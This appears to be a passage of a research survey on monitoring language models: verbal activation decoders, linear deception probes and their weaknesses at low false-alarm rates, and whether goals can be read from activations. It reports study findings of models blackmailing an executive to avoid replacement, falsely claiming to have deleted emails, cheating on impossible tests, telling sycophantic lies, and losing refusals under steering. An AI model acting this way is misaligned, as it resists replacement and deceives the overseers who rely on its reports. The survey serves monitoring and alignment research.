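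Building a decoder from a copy of the audited model can also cause the decoder to miss information. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that oracles built from a Taboo model, which is trained not to say its secret word, rarely recovered that word. This training may have carried over to the oracles.

### Confident invention

Verbal decoders also make things up. In an example from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a model was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, and the oracle's output mentioned the letters in "BANANA". The errors in NLA descriptions are usually closer to the subject. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text had not mentioned.

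Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. These checks used claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text, but there is no equivalent way to check a claim about a model's motives.

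A good reconstruction does not solve this problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that the text describes it correctly. A library's shelf mark, for example, identifies a book without describing its contents. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately.

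Bazzani and Mossing's results support this argument. As they trained their NLAs for longer, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at indicating when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem. They also rewarded claims that a second model could verify. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, but doing it only for the last 50 steps made the claims more accurate, with little loss on most of the other tests.

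Sampling several answers from an oracle helps show how much to trust them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four oracles that were correct on 17% to 65% of samples. For free-text answers, the best-calibrated measure of confidence was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. But agreement can't reveal an error that the oracle makes every time, such as a stereotype from its own training.

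Comparing decoders may help with that, but they often describe different things. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an oracle's answer and an NLA's description of the same activation shared only a minority of their concepts. An auditor therefore can't treat a concept's absence from a decoder's output as evidence that the activation doesn't contain it.

### Averaging over long transcripts

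An NLA writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the work by averaging the activations over a window and describing the average. Averaging weakens a signal that appears at only one token, but a signal present at every token keeps its full strength while unrelated content averages out.

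Bazzani and Mossing saw both effects. Taboo models mostly represent the secret word at the start of a reply, so wider windows made it harder to find. In another test, Qwen had to complete office tasks with a broken tool, and it invented the missing information without admitting it. Descriptions of the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records", which became more common as the window grew, until the window was longer than the passage. A signal that is dense within a passage can therefore be easier to read than a brief one. But the fabrication results varied a lot between training runs, so they did not use this test to compare NLAs.

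### What is present and what matters

A decoder can describe an activation accurately without explaining the model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether oracles and NLAs help to predict the effect of changing a prompt. The team includes developers of both tools. In one example, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

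For thousands of such cases, they had measured how much an edit changed the behaviour. They then gave an AI agent the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Oracles, NLAs and SAEs all failed to improve the agent's predictions over the transcript alone. The result held for two target models and for agents from three companies.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But when that part of the prompt did affect the behaviour, the NLA descriptions explicitly stated the connection in only 0.6% of cases. Bazzani and Mossing had a similar problem when they used NLAs to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and adding activations from more layers and tokens to the NLA's input did not help. They suggest that activations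 may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agent intervene on the model, because running the edited prompt would have revealed the answer. An auditor who can run edited prompts can find a cause more directly that way than by querying a decoder.

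## Is there a direction for deception, and what do monitors miss?

A linear probe adds almost no computation to running a model, so a developer could apply one to every reply, whereas a natural language autoencoder is far too slow for that. Many deception probes follow a recipe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends. Researchers give the model each factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They then train the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart, which produces a single direction. Whether that direction also detects flattery or a concealed mistake depends partly on whether the model represents them in the same way as instructed deception.

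### An illustration with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a model represents every kind of deception in one plane. Each kind moves the activation 3 units away from the honest average, at its own angle, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects every direction equally. A linear probe points along 0° and needs a threshold of 2.33 to flag only 1% of honest replies. Lies at an angle θ have an average score of 3 cos θ, so the probe catches fewer of them as θ grows. A second detector measures only the distance from the honest average and needs a threshold of 3.03 for the same 1%.

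| Angle of the lie | Linear probe, AUROC | Linear probe, lies caught | Distance, lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 75% | 55% |
| 60° | 0.86 | 20% | 55% |
| 90° | 0.50 | 1% | 55% |
| 180° | 0.02 | 0% | 55% |

The AUROC, the chance that a random lie scores above a random honest reply, understates the damage. At 60° it is still 0.86, although the probe misses four lies in five. At 180° it is close to zero, but lies reliably score below honest replies, so someone who knew this could still tell them apart by reversing the sign.

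A linear probe aimed between two kinds of lies can catch more of both than a distance detector. If the lies that matter are at 0° and 60°, a probe at 30° catches 61% of each. If they are at 0° and 90°, the best compromise catches only 42% of each, and the distance detector does better. The distance detector gets worse as the number of dimensions grows, because it adds up the noise from all of them. With the same signal somewhere in ten dimensions, it would catch about a quarter of the lies. It would also flag anything else that moved activations in the plane, such as writing fiction.

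In this example, each kind of lie has its own straight direction and most replies contain no lie, so nothing is curved or dense. The example concerns only the number of directions and how far apart they are.

### Truth and negation

Researchers looked for a direction for truth before they looked for one for deception. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and traced this to a two-dimensional subspace. If g is the part of the truth signal that stays the same under negation and p is the part that flips, then true and false statements differ by

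g + p for affirmative statements, and g − p for negated ones

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured both directions in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, using facts in four forms, such as "The Sun is a star", "The Sun is a planet" and their negations. An axis fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine between the two truth directions was −0.415, an angle of about 115°. The shared direction g had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements. One linear probe can therefore handle both affirmative and negated statements, like the probe at 30° in the illustration, if its training data includes both.

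When all the statements were affirmative, a second dimension didn't help. On 45 pairs of familiar facts, a classifier with two coordinates scored 0.931 and the single axis scored 0.938. A full linear probe scored 0.989, and its lead was much larger on a mixture of two datasets, at 0.841 against 0.638. Vicidomini interprets the gap as a sign that truth takes up more dimensions when the facts are varied or unfamiliar. But a linear probe also uses only one direction, so the gap shows only that the axis along which pairs of statements differ most is not the best direction for separating true statements from false ones.

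### Nearly perpendicular directions for correct answers

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, calculated a direction for each of three tasks from only fifty questions. They subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. The tasks were science questions, school biology, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In five models with one to eight billion parameters, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.17. The clearest exceptions were about 0.3, in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

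Directions transferred unevenly between tasks. In the three smallest models, choosing answers with the science direction raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 percentage points compared with using the model's own probabilities. A direction fitted on TruthfulQA itself raised it by 38 to 45 points. On a test of plausible sentence endings, the science direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points.

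However, the cosines don't explain this pattern very well. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the science direction raised accuracy on biology by 20 points, although the cosine between the two tasks' directions was below 0.16. One reason may be that a direction estimated from fifty examples contains noise, which pulls cosines towards zero even when the underlying directions agree. Another may be that activations vary far more along some directions than others, while an ordinary cosine gives every direction the same weight.

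Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for the uneven variation. For two probes a and b, they calculate

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. Across pairs of datasets in Llama 3.3 70B, this number predicted how well a probe trained on one would work on the other with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The result is less surprising than it looks, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If b separates that data almost perfectly, any probe whose scores closely follow b's will do well too. Calculating it also requires a probe trained on the new kind of lie, so it can't warn a developer about lies nobody has collected.

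Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, asked whether the boundary between correct and incorrect answers is curved. In all 11 models they tested on TruthfulQA, the two groups of answers were easiest to tell apart in a subspace of two to eight dimensions. In nine models, they compared a linear probe with more flexible classifiers, and the AUROCs differed by no more than 0.02. Dividing each group into several clusters made detection slightly worse. The groups look like two clouds of points, with one shifted from the other in a straight line.

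A probe trained only on TruthfulQA scored 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets raised the score on a held-out dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models. The older GPT-2 models improved by at most 0.05. More varied training data helped far more than a more flexible classifier.

### Lies that truth probes miss

A wrong answer is a lie only if the model has the right one available. To collect lies, Ying and colleagues recorded Llama's answer to a science or mathematics question, then asked again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on one another's data but scored only about 0.55 on these lies.

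One linear probe trained on examples of every kind of lie it was tested on did well on all of them, so a shared direction does exist. The result is a good argument for varied training data, but it doesn't show that the probe would detect a new kind of lie.

The gap between sycophancy and the rest seems to come partly from the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version. Smaller Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern.

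*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because the scenario gave it a reason to. The cosine similarity between the directions for instructed and spontaneous lies was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. A probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on instructed ones, while the best probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on spontaneous ones. Cosine similarity is the same both ways, so it can't explain this difference on its own. Spontaneous lies may produce a weaker signal. The lower score is more relevant to monitoring, because most training sets consist of instructed lies and a deployed model would lie without being told to.

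### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which choices most affect probe performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts.

A separate comparison used instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement pair raised it to 0.721, and choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

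The larger gain is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing its test results, and the best of many probes will look good partly by luck. When they chose on half of a dataset and tested on the other half, the same probe came first in both halves 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the gain isn't all luck. On artificial lies of a known type, the probe written for that type beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the best three in only eight. Many of the probes also gave similar scores. Those for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other types had correlations of 0.84 or more, so the model doesn't seem to have 16 separate directions.

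Linear probes trained on part of each test dataset did far better than any of these, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So there were directions that could recover most of the missing performance, but training on the instruction pairs did not find them. Some of these directions may track quirks of a dataset rather than deception.

### Do more flexible probes help?

If a model represents lies at many angles or along a curve, a probe that can read a plane or draw a curved boundary should have an advantage. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, July 2026) compared several types of probe on Mistral Small 3.1. It trained them on a supplementary set of lies and tested them on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models wrote. The "plane" probe uses the two-dimensional truth subspace of Bürger and colleagues, and the polynomial probe can multiply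 pairs of coordinates. The table gives AUROCs for probes two-thirds of the way through the model.

| What the model lies about | Linear | Plane | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example that it is human | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Whether it knows a hazardous answer | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

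Averaged over this layer and an earlier one, the linear probe scored 0.47, the plane 0.48 and the polynomial 0.42. On Gemma 2 27B, the polynomial probe scored slightly higher, at 0.54 against 0.49. SAE features did about as well as the original activations.

This is evidence that flexibility doesn't make up for narrow training data. It is weaker evidence that the lies are represented linearly, because a plane learned from one set of lies may not contain the direction of another. Moustafa and colleagues also trained a separate probe on each test set, and these probes averaged 0.93 on Mistral. But they read the activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", so the result doesn't show how much signal was available in the reply.

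The scores near 0.13 could come from a probe that reacts to wording, which is a simpler explanation than an unusual shape. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined the same type of lie in Llama 3.3 70B, and 125 of the 139 lies were denials such as "I do not know the answer". A rule that flagged every denial, without reading any activations, would have an AUROC of 0.916, so a probe that had learned to treat denials as honest would score about 0.08. Moustafa and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the model represents these lies in the opposite way to ordinary fabrication.

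In *Telling FIBS* (2026), an ensemble of linear probes scored 0.89 on politically motivated falsehoods, an ensemble of small neural networks scored 0.94, and another type of probe, called EFC, scored 0.98. This suggests that linear probes sometimes miss useful information that more flexible probes can detect. That information may not lie on a curve, because a flexible decoder can also beat a linear probe on straight features.

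### One false alarm in a hundred

A monitor that flags 1% of honest replies will produce 10,000 false alarms per million, so few developers could tolerate a much higher rate. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, show how much a high AUROC can hide. They gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and added pressures such as a broken file or an order from a supposed authority. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of queries, deleted nothing, and told the user that it had deleted every eligible email thread.

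The probe for false claims in Gemini's reports had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. In the illustration, a probe with almost the same AUROC catches 75% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so the AUROC alone doesn't determine how useful a monitor will be.

These percentages are rough because there were only 37 deceptive runs, so 18.9% means seven runs. Zhang and colleagues also counted detections per run but false alarms per turn. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If the turns were independent, a false alarm rate of 1% per turn would mean at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest runs of that length.

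Zhang and colleagues replayed Gemini's transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and their probe read that model's activations instead of Gemini's. The probe can therefore learn to detect when a report conflicts with earlier tool outputs, but it can't access anything Gemini represented but didn't write down, so its misses aren't evidence about the geometry of deception inside Gemini.

Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors on Liars' Bench, using each model's own activations. With thresholds set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any of four models. Choosing the threshold on ordinary instructions instead can set it too high. On false denials of knowledge, a probe at Llama's middle layer ranked lies above honest answers fairly well, but all the scores were below the threshold, so it flagged none of the lies.

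*Telling FIBS* compared probes with a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3, both at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best probes caught more of the steps an agent took after it began misbehaving. The largest gap was 25 to 28 percentage points, on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. All of the probes did much worse on the smallest model in each family, so the poor results from small models may not carry over to large ones.

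### Wrong labels can look like a weak probe

Bad labels can make a monitor miss lies, so missed lies don't by themselves show that deception has a complicated shape. Suppose a detector is perfect, but 2% of the examples labelled "honest" are really lies. To flag only 1% of the examples labelled "honest", we have to set the threshold high enough to exclude half of the mislabelled lies, which also excludes half of the other lies. The detector then catches 50% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, although its AUROC is 0.99.

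If 4.2% of the examples labelled honest were actually lies, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 0.979. It would catch 24% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 48% at 2% and all of them at 5%. This is close to the pattern in *AgentDecept*. The match shows that such a result can be explained without geometry, though it doesn't show that the labels are wrong. The same numbers would arise if the labels were right and the probe gave a few honest reports the same scores as deceptive ones.

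There are good reasons to doubt deception labels. *The Point of No Return* (2026) reports that human judgements of deception are known to be noisy, so it derives the labels in its five test environments mechanically. In Luikham's study, a language-model judge agreed with a human about fabrication on 85% of the responses they compared. Cooney and colleagues (2026), cited by Al Zami and colleagues, found that models fine-tuned to lie often don't hold the belief they are supposed to be denying. The sycophantic lies that Ying and colleagues collected have a similar weakness, because a model that switches its answer after reading that the user has a doctorate may have changed its estimate of which answer is right.

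### Several concepts called "truth" or "lying"

A probe can also learn something that usually accompanies deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to show this. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. When the model is talking to an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn to read either one.

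After reinforcement learning, Gemma 2 9B lied to the rival on every test trial. A linear truth probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on those trials, as if the model had hidden or inverted the truth. A linear probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations.

The true bit is the product of the required answer and the listener's role, much as the colour of a piece in Othello is a product of two other variables. A linear probe can't multiply them, so the activations must represent the true bit more directly. This isn't surprising, since the prompt states the true bit, and Jayabahu acknowledges that the probe may be reading a copy retained from the prompt. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples. The experiment shows that a very low score isn't evidence of lost information, but it doesn't show how often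 this kind of ambiguity explains failures elsewhere.

Other probes have the same problem in less artificial settings. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models to adopt personas, such as a conspiracy theorist, that hold false beliefs, and tested eight published probes. Many of the probes strongly tracked whether the model was following instructions, or how likely its reply was, instead of whether the reply was true. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, a system prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, and the standard probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive, perhaps because it went against the assigned role.

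The word "lie" can be ambiguous too. Ying and colleagues told a model to pretend to be dishonest, then counted its true statements as lies because they violated the user's expectations. A probe trained on these examples scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Two probes for "lying" can disagree because researchers defined lying differently, even if the model represents each meaning along a single direction.

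### New formats and missing signals

Some probes fail because the text they monitor differs from their training data in ways unrelated to deception. Armstrong and colleagues' science direction worked on short answers in a fixed format. When they used it to choose among five answers a model had written freely, accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points, although perfect choices would have raised it by 10.7. They attribute this failure to the difference in format.

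A probe can also look better than it is when its training and test data share a format. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe transferred perfectly between lies about history, geography and science, but notes that it may have learned to recognise the prompt template all three topics shared.

There may also be nothing to detect, since an agent that has lost track of a failed tool call may write a false report without representing it as false. A probe's score also depends on which tokens it reads. In Luikham's experiment, a probe on the last token of the prompt scored only 0.604 for spontaneous lies, compared with 0.981 on the tokens of the reply. Yet steering vectors calculated at that same prompt token were the most effective at changing whether Llama lied, so a probe's failure doesn't show that the activation plays no part.

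Al Zami and colleagues tried to separate the signal for a lie from its wording by collecting replies from Llama that consisted of exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and 112 were honest. Directions based on honest and deceptive role-play distinguished the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions did.

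They then built a different direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, with the same scripted denial after each. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of four models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. This direction seems to detect whether the model knows the answer, which reveals a lie only when the model has just denied knowing it. The two sets of questions also differed in topic and form, and a text classifier told them apart 95% of the time. With a second, more closely matched set of questions, the classifier was still right 86% of the time, but the resulting direction met all the criteria the researchers had fixed in advance.

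### Narrow regions

*Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that deceptive answers flip more easily than honest ones when researchers paraphrase the question, sample another answer or add noise to the activations. The paper proposes that this happens because deception occupies narrower regions of activation space. If so, a probe fitted to a broad average could miss those regions. However, any answer that was only slightly more probable than the alternative would also flip easily, whatever the shape of its region, so a fair test would compare honest and deceptive answers of equal probability.

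Separate straight directions are a much better supported geometric explanation than curves. Training on more kinds of lie often makes a failing linear probe work, while making the probe more flexible has usually changed little. But some of the separation between directions may come from labels, wording or format rather than from how the model represents deception.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

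Researchers could test these explanations together in one model. They would need several kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge, agreeing with a mistaken user and hiding a failed tool call. They would first establish the model's belief by asking several times, in different words and without pressure, and keep only the cases where its answers were consistent. Each lie would have an honest counterpart with the same wording. Half of the lies would follow the model's instructions and half would go against them, so that a probe couldn't identify lies by detecting obedience.

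Researchers would then train linear and flexible probes on the same number of examples, from the same layers and tokens. They would train some probes on every kind of lie and others on all but one, and use a text-only classifier as a control. They should compare all the detectors at a 1% false-alarm rate on thousands of new honest replies, because with 300 replies only three would determine the threshold.

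| Explanation for the misses | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A curve, or angles too far apart for one line | With every kind of lie in training, flexible probes clearly beat linear ones |
| Separate straight directions | Linear probes miss the kind left out of training but catch it once they have seen it, and flexibility adds little |
| Poor labels | Removing cases with inconsistent beliefs improves every type of probe |
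| Several concepts under one name | Scores follow obedience or the likelihood of the reply when these disagree with lying |
| Different text in training and use | Probes miss a familiar kind of lie when its topic or format is new |
| No internal signal | No probe beats the text classifier at any layer or token, even with every kind of lie in training |

More than one of these could be true, and "no internal signal" would always be a provisional conclusion, since a better probe might find one. Researchers have already done parts of the experiment: Al Zami and colleagues matched the wording of lies and honest replies, and Jayabahu separated the truth from the answer the task requires. Checking the model's beliefs is probably the hardest part to scale up. It is feasible for a factual answer but much less so for a hidden goal.

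## Can a model's goals be read from its activations?

It is less clear what researchers should look for when they search a model for a hidden goal than when they check whether it has lied about a fact. They know what the true answer to a factual question looks like, but people use the word "goal" for at least three things.

| What "goal" means | Example | What a monitor could hope to find |
|---|---|---|
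| A current target | The word a model plans to end a line on, or the square an agent plans to push a box to | A representation that appears before the action, predicts it, and changes it when edited |
| A standing tendency | Flattering users in many kinds of conversation | A signal that rises where the tendency shows, or a difference between two versions of a model |
| An objective the model can state | A rule from training that the model can put into words | The content of the rule, in the activations or in what the model is close to writing |

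A model may consistently pursue an outcome that it cannot describe, or describe an objective that it never acts on.

### A tendency that nothing represents

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith argues that a tendency can be real even if the system doesn't represent it anywhere. The argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations, such as a cell in a spreadsheet, from tacit ones, which exist only in how the whole system behaves. Suppose we say that someone finds a legal chess move by picturing the board. They still have to find a legal move on the pictured board, which is almost the same problem. The explanation has to end in a mechanism that produces legal moves without looking up a rule.

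A complete list of a model's features could leave out its goals. Many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their genetic success, but they do it through many separate behaviours, and nothing inside them needs to represent that aim. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a search 200 moves deep. Smith grants that some variable must register the choice, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole.

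Dennett's example was a chess program that reliably brings its queen out early. A simple program could do this by picking whichever move would give White the most legal moves next turn if Black did nothing. After both sides have advanced the king's pawn two squares, moving the king's knight to f3 leaves White with 27 moves. Moving the queen to g4 or h5 leaves 39, more than any alternative, so the program brings its queen out on move two. A monitor could read the counts 27 and 39 and predict the move, but it would find no variable for "bring the queen out early", because the rule doesn't mention the queen.

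This shows that a tendency can exist without a representation, but not that learned tendencies usually do. A neural network trained to play like this program would still have to work out, in each position, that a queen move was best, and a probe might detect that before the move. The probe would then be detecting a decision about one position rather than the tendency, which holds across many. Training a probe to detect the tendency itself would require examples with and without it, or with different degrees of it. A network that always favours early queen moves provides no examples without the tendency, so researchers would need a second network for comparison, or situations in which the tendency gets stronger or weaker.

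AlphaZero is also an imperfect guide to trained networks because programmers wrote its search procedure. A network that learned to plan by itself is a better test.

### Reading plans in a box-pushing game

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to plan ahead. The network learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure. It has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square.

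For each square, a linear probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. A second set of probes did the same for the agent's own movements. Each probe took the 32 numbers for one square as input and had five possible outputs (four directions and "never"), so it had only 160 weights. A probe this small can't plan a route from a single square, and the same kind of probe did far worse on the raw board, so the probes weren't doing the planning themselves.

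The probes' predicted arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves before acting, the probes' predictions became more accurate while it waited.

To test whether the agent uses these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the squares on the short route and the appropriate arrow at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these interventions with adding directions from untrained, random probes.

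| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Random | Box's route, trained probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, perhaps because disturbing the squares on the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. Their success varied greatly from one random probe to another. The trained probes did much better at every layer, so the agent does seem to act on the plan they read. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) read a Sokoban network's plans from individual channels, without probes.

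These are current targets. The experiments don't show whether the network represents anywhere the objective of getting boxes onto targets, which is the same in every level. The closest result for a language model comes from the experiment described earlier, which sometimes changed a planned rhyme.

### Persona vectors

Traits such as sycophancy are closer to lasting tendencies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the "persona vectors" that Chen and colleagues developed to monitor and control such traits. The method starts from a plain-language description of the trait and produces two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without. Like the steering vectors described earlier, a persona vector is the difference between the two groups' averages. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far an activation lies along this vector.

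The method supplies the missing comparison by getting one model to produce both kinds of behaviour. But if the model acts out the trait on instruction, the vector may fail to detect the trait when it appears unprompted, as happened with many deception probes. Because the vector is the difference between two averages, it also can't show whether the model represents the trait along a curve.

### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

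*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tests in much more detail how such vectors affect behaviour. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. The vector for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average over all the emotions. They also removed from each vector the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

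In one test, an AI assistant learned from company emails that a new system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering away from "calm" raised it to 66%. Steering away from "desperate" or towards "calm" reduced it to zero. The steering vector was 5% as long as a typical activation.

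The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they moved from steering strongly against "desperate" to steering strongly toward it, the share of runs in which the model cheated rose from about 5% to about 70%. On one task, a steered model that cheated showed no sign of desperation in its text, so a monitor that looked for emotional language would have missed it. The researchers had added the "desperate" signal themselves in that run, but in an unsteered run on the same task, the signal rose with each failed test and fell once the cheat had worked.

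But desperation isn't a goal, and we can use the vector to predict that the model is more likely to take drastic action without knowing what the action is for. The effects of steering with emotion vectors also don't fit a simple scale from good motives to bad ones. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Steering towards "angry" increased it at first, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

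A separate experiment measured preferences, which are closer to goals. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, enough to raise a 50% chance of being chosen to 77%. Steering with "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points, enough to reduce a 50% chance to 15%. These are stated preferences, and the experiment didn't test whether the model would act on them.

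None of this shows that the model feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues stress. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) assesses the evidence that language models have states that function as good or bad, and repeats this caution.

### Looking for a state that persists

The emotion vectors follow whatever emotion is relevant to the current phrase, whether it is the user's, a fictional character's or the assistant's. A lasting tendency might instead leave a signal on every token.

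Sofroniew and colleagues therefore trained another probe to look for a lasting emotional state. They used dialogues in which a speaker had one of 15 emotions but might hide it or talk about something else. The probe's accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, the passages it responded to most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The researchers suggest that a lasting state, if there is one, may be non-linear, or that the model may retrieve the emotion from earlier tokens through attention when needed. Their search, which was for emotions rather than goals, found no convincing evidence of an always-present signal.

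Comparing the finished model with the base model was more productive. Just before the assistant's reply, the finished model had higher readings on the vectors for "brooding" and "gloomy" and lower readings on those for "playful" and "spiteful". The changes were similar on neutral and emotionally challenging prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. A general tendency could produce this pattern, but the comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both versions.

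### How circular is the ring of emotions?

Psychologists often arrange emotions in a circle with two axes, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). In Claude, the first principal component of the emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66. Together, the two components explain only 41% of the variation between the vectors. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds valence and arousal axes. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the pattern surprising, since simple word embeddings might show it too.

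Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, report a circle in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 3 models. They fitted valence and arousal axes to the models' own ratings of 27 emotion words, projected a vector for each emotion onto them, and measured

circularity = average distance from the centre / standard deviation of that distance

A perfect circle would score infinity, and points spread evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8. Llama scored 4.1, the smaller Qwen model 3.1, and the larger Qwen model 2.8. The larger Qwen model's result therefore isn't evidence of a ring, and even Llama's ring is loose.

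The plane does affect behaviour. Steering Llama towards high arousal reduced its refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 87% to 5%, while random directions had no systematic effect. Sun and colleagues propose that steering may directly change the odds of certain words, because words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "can't", lie in a different part of the plane from words such as "sure". If so, steering can change what the model does without changing anything like a motive. Each steering vector pushed the activations in a straight line, so the experiment tests whether the plane matters, but not whether the circular arrangement does.

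### Objectives a model can put into words

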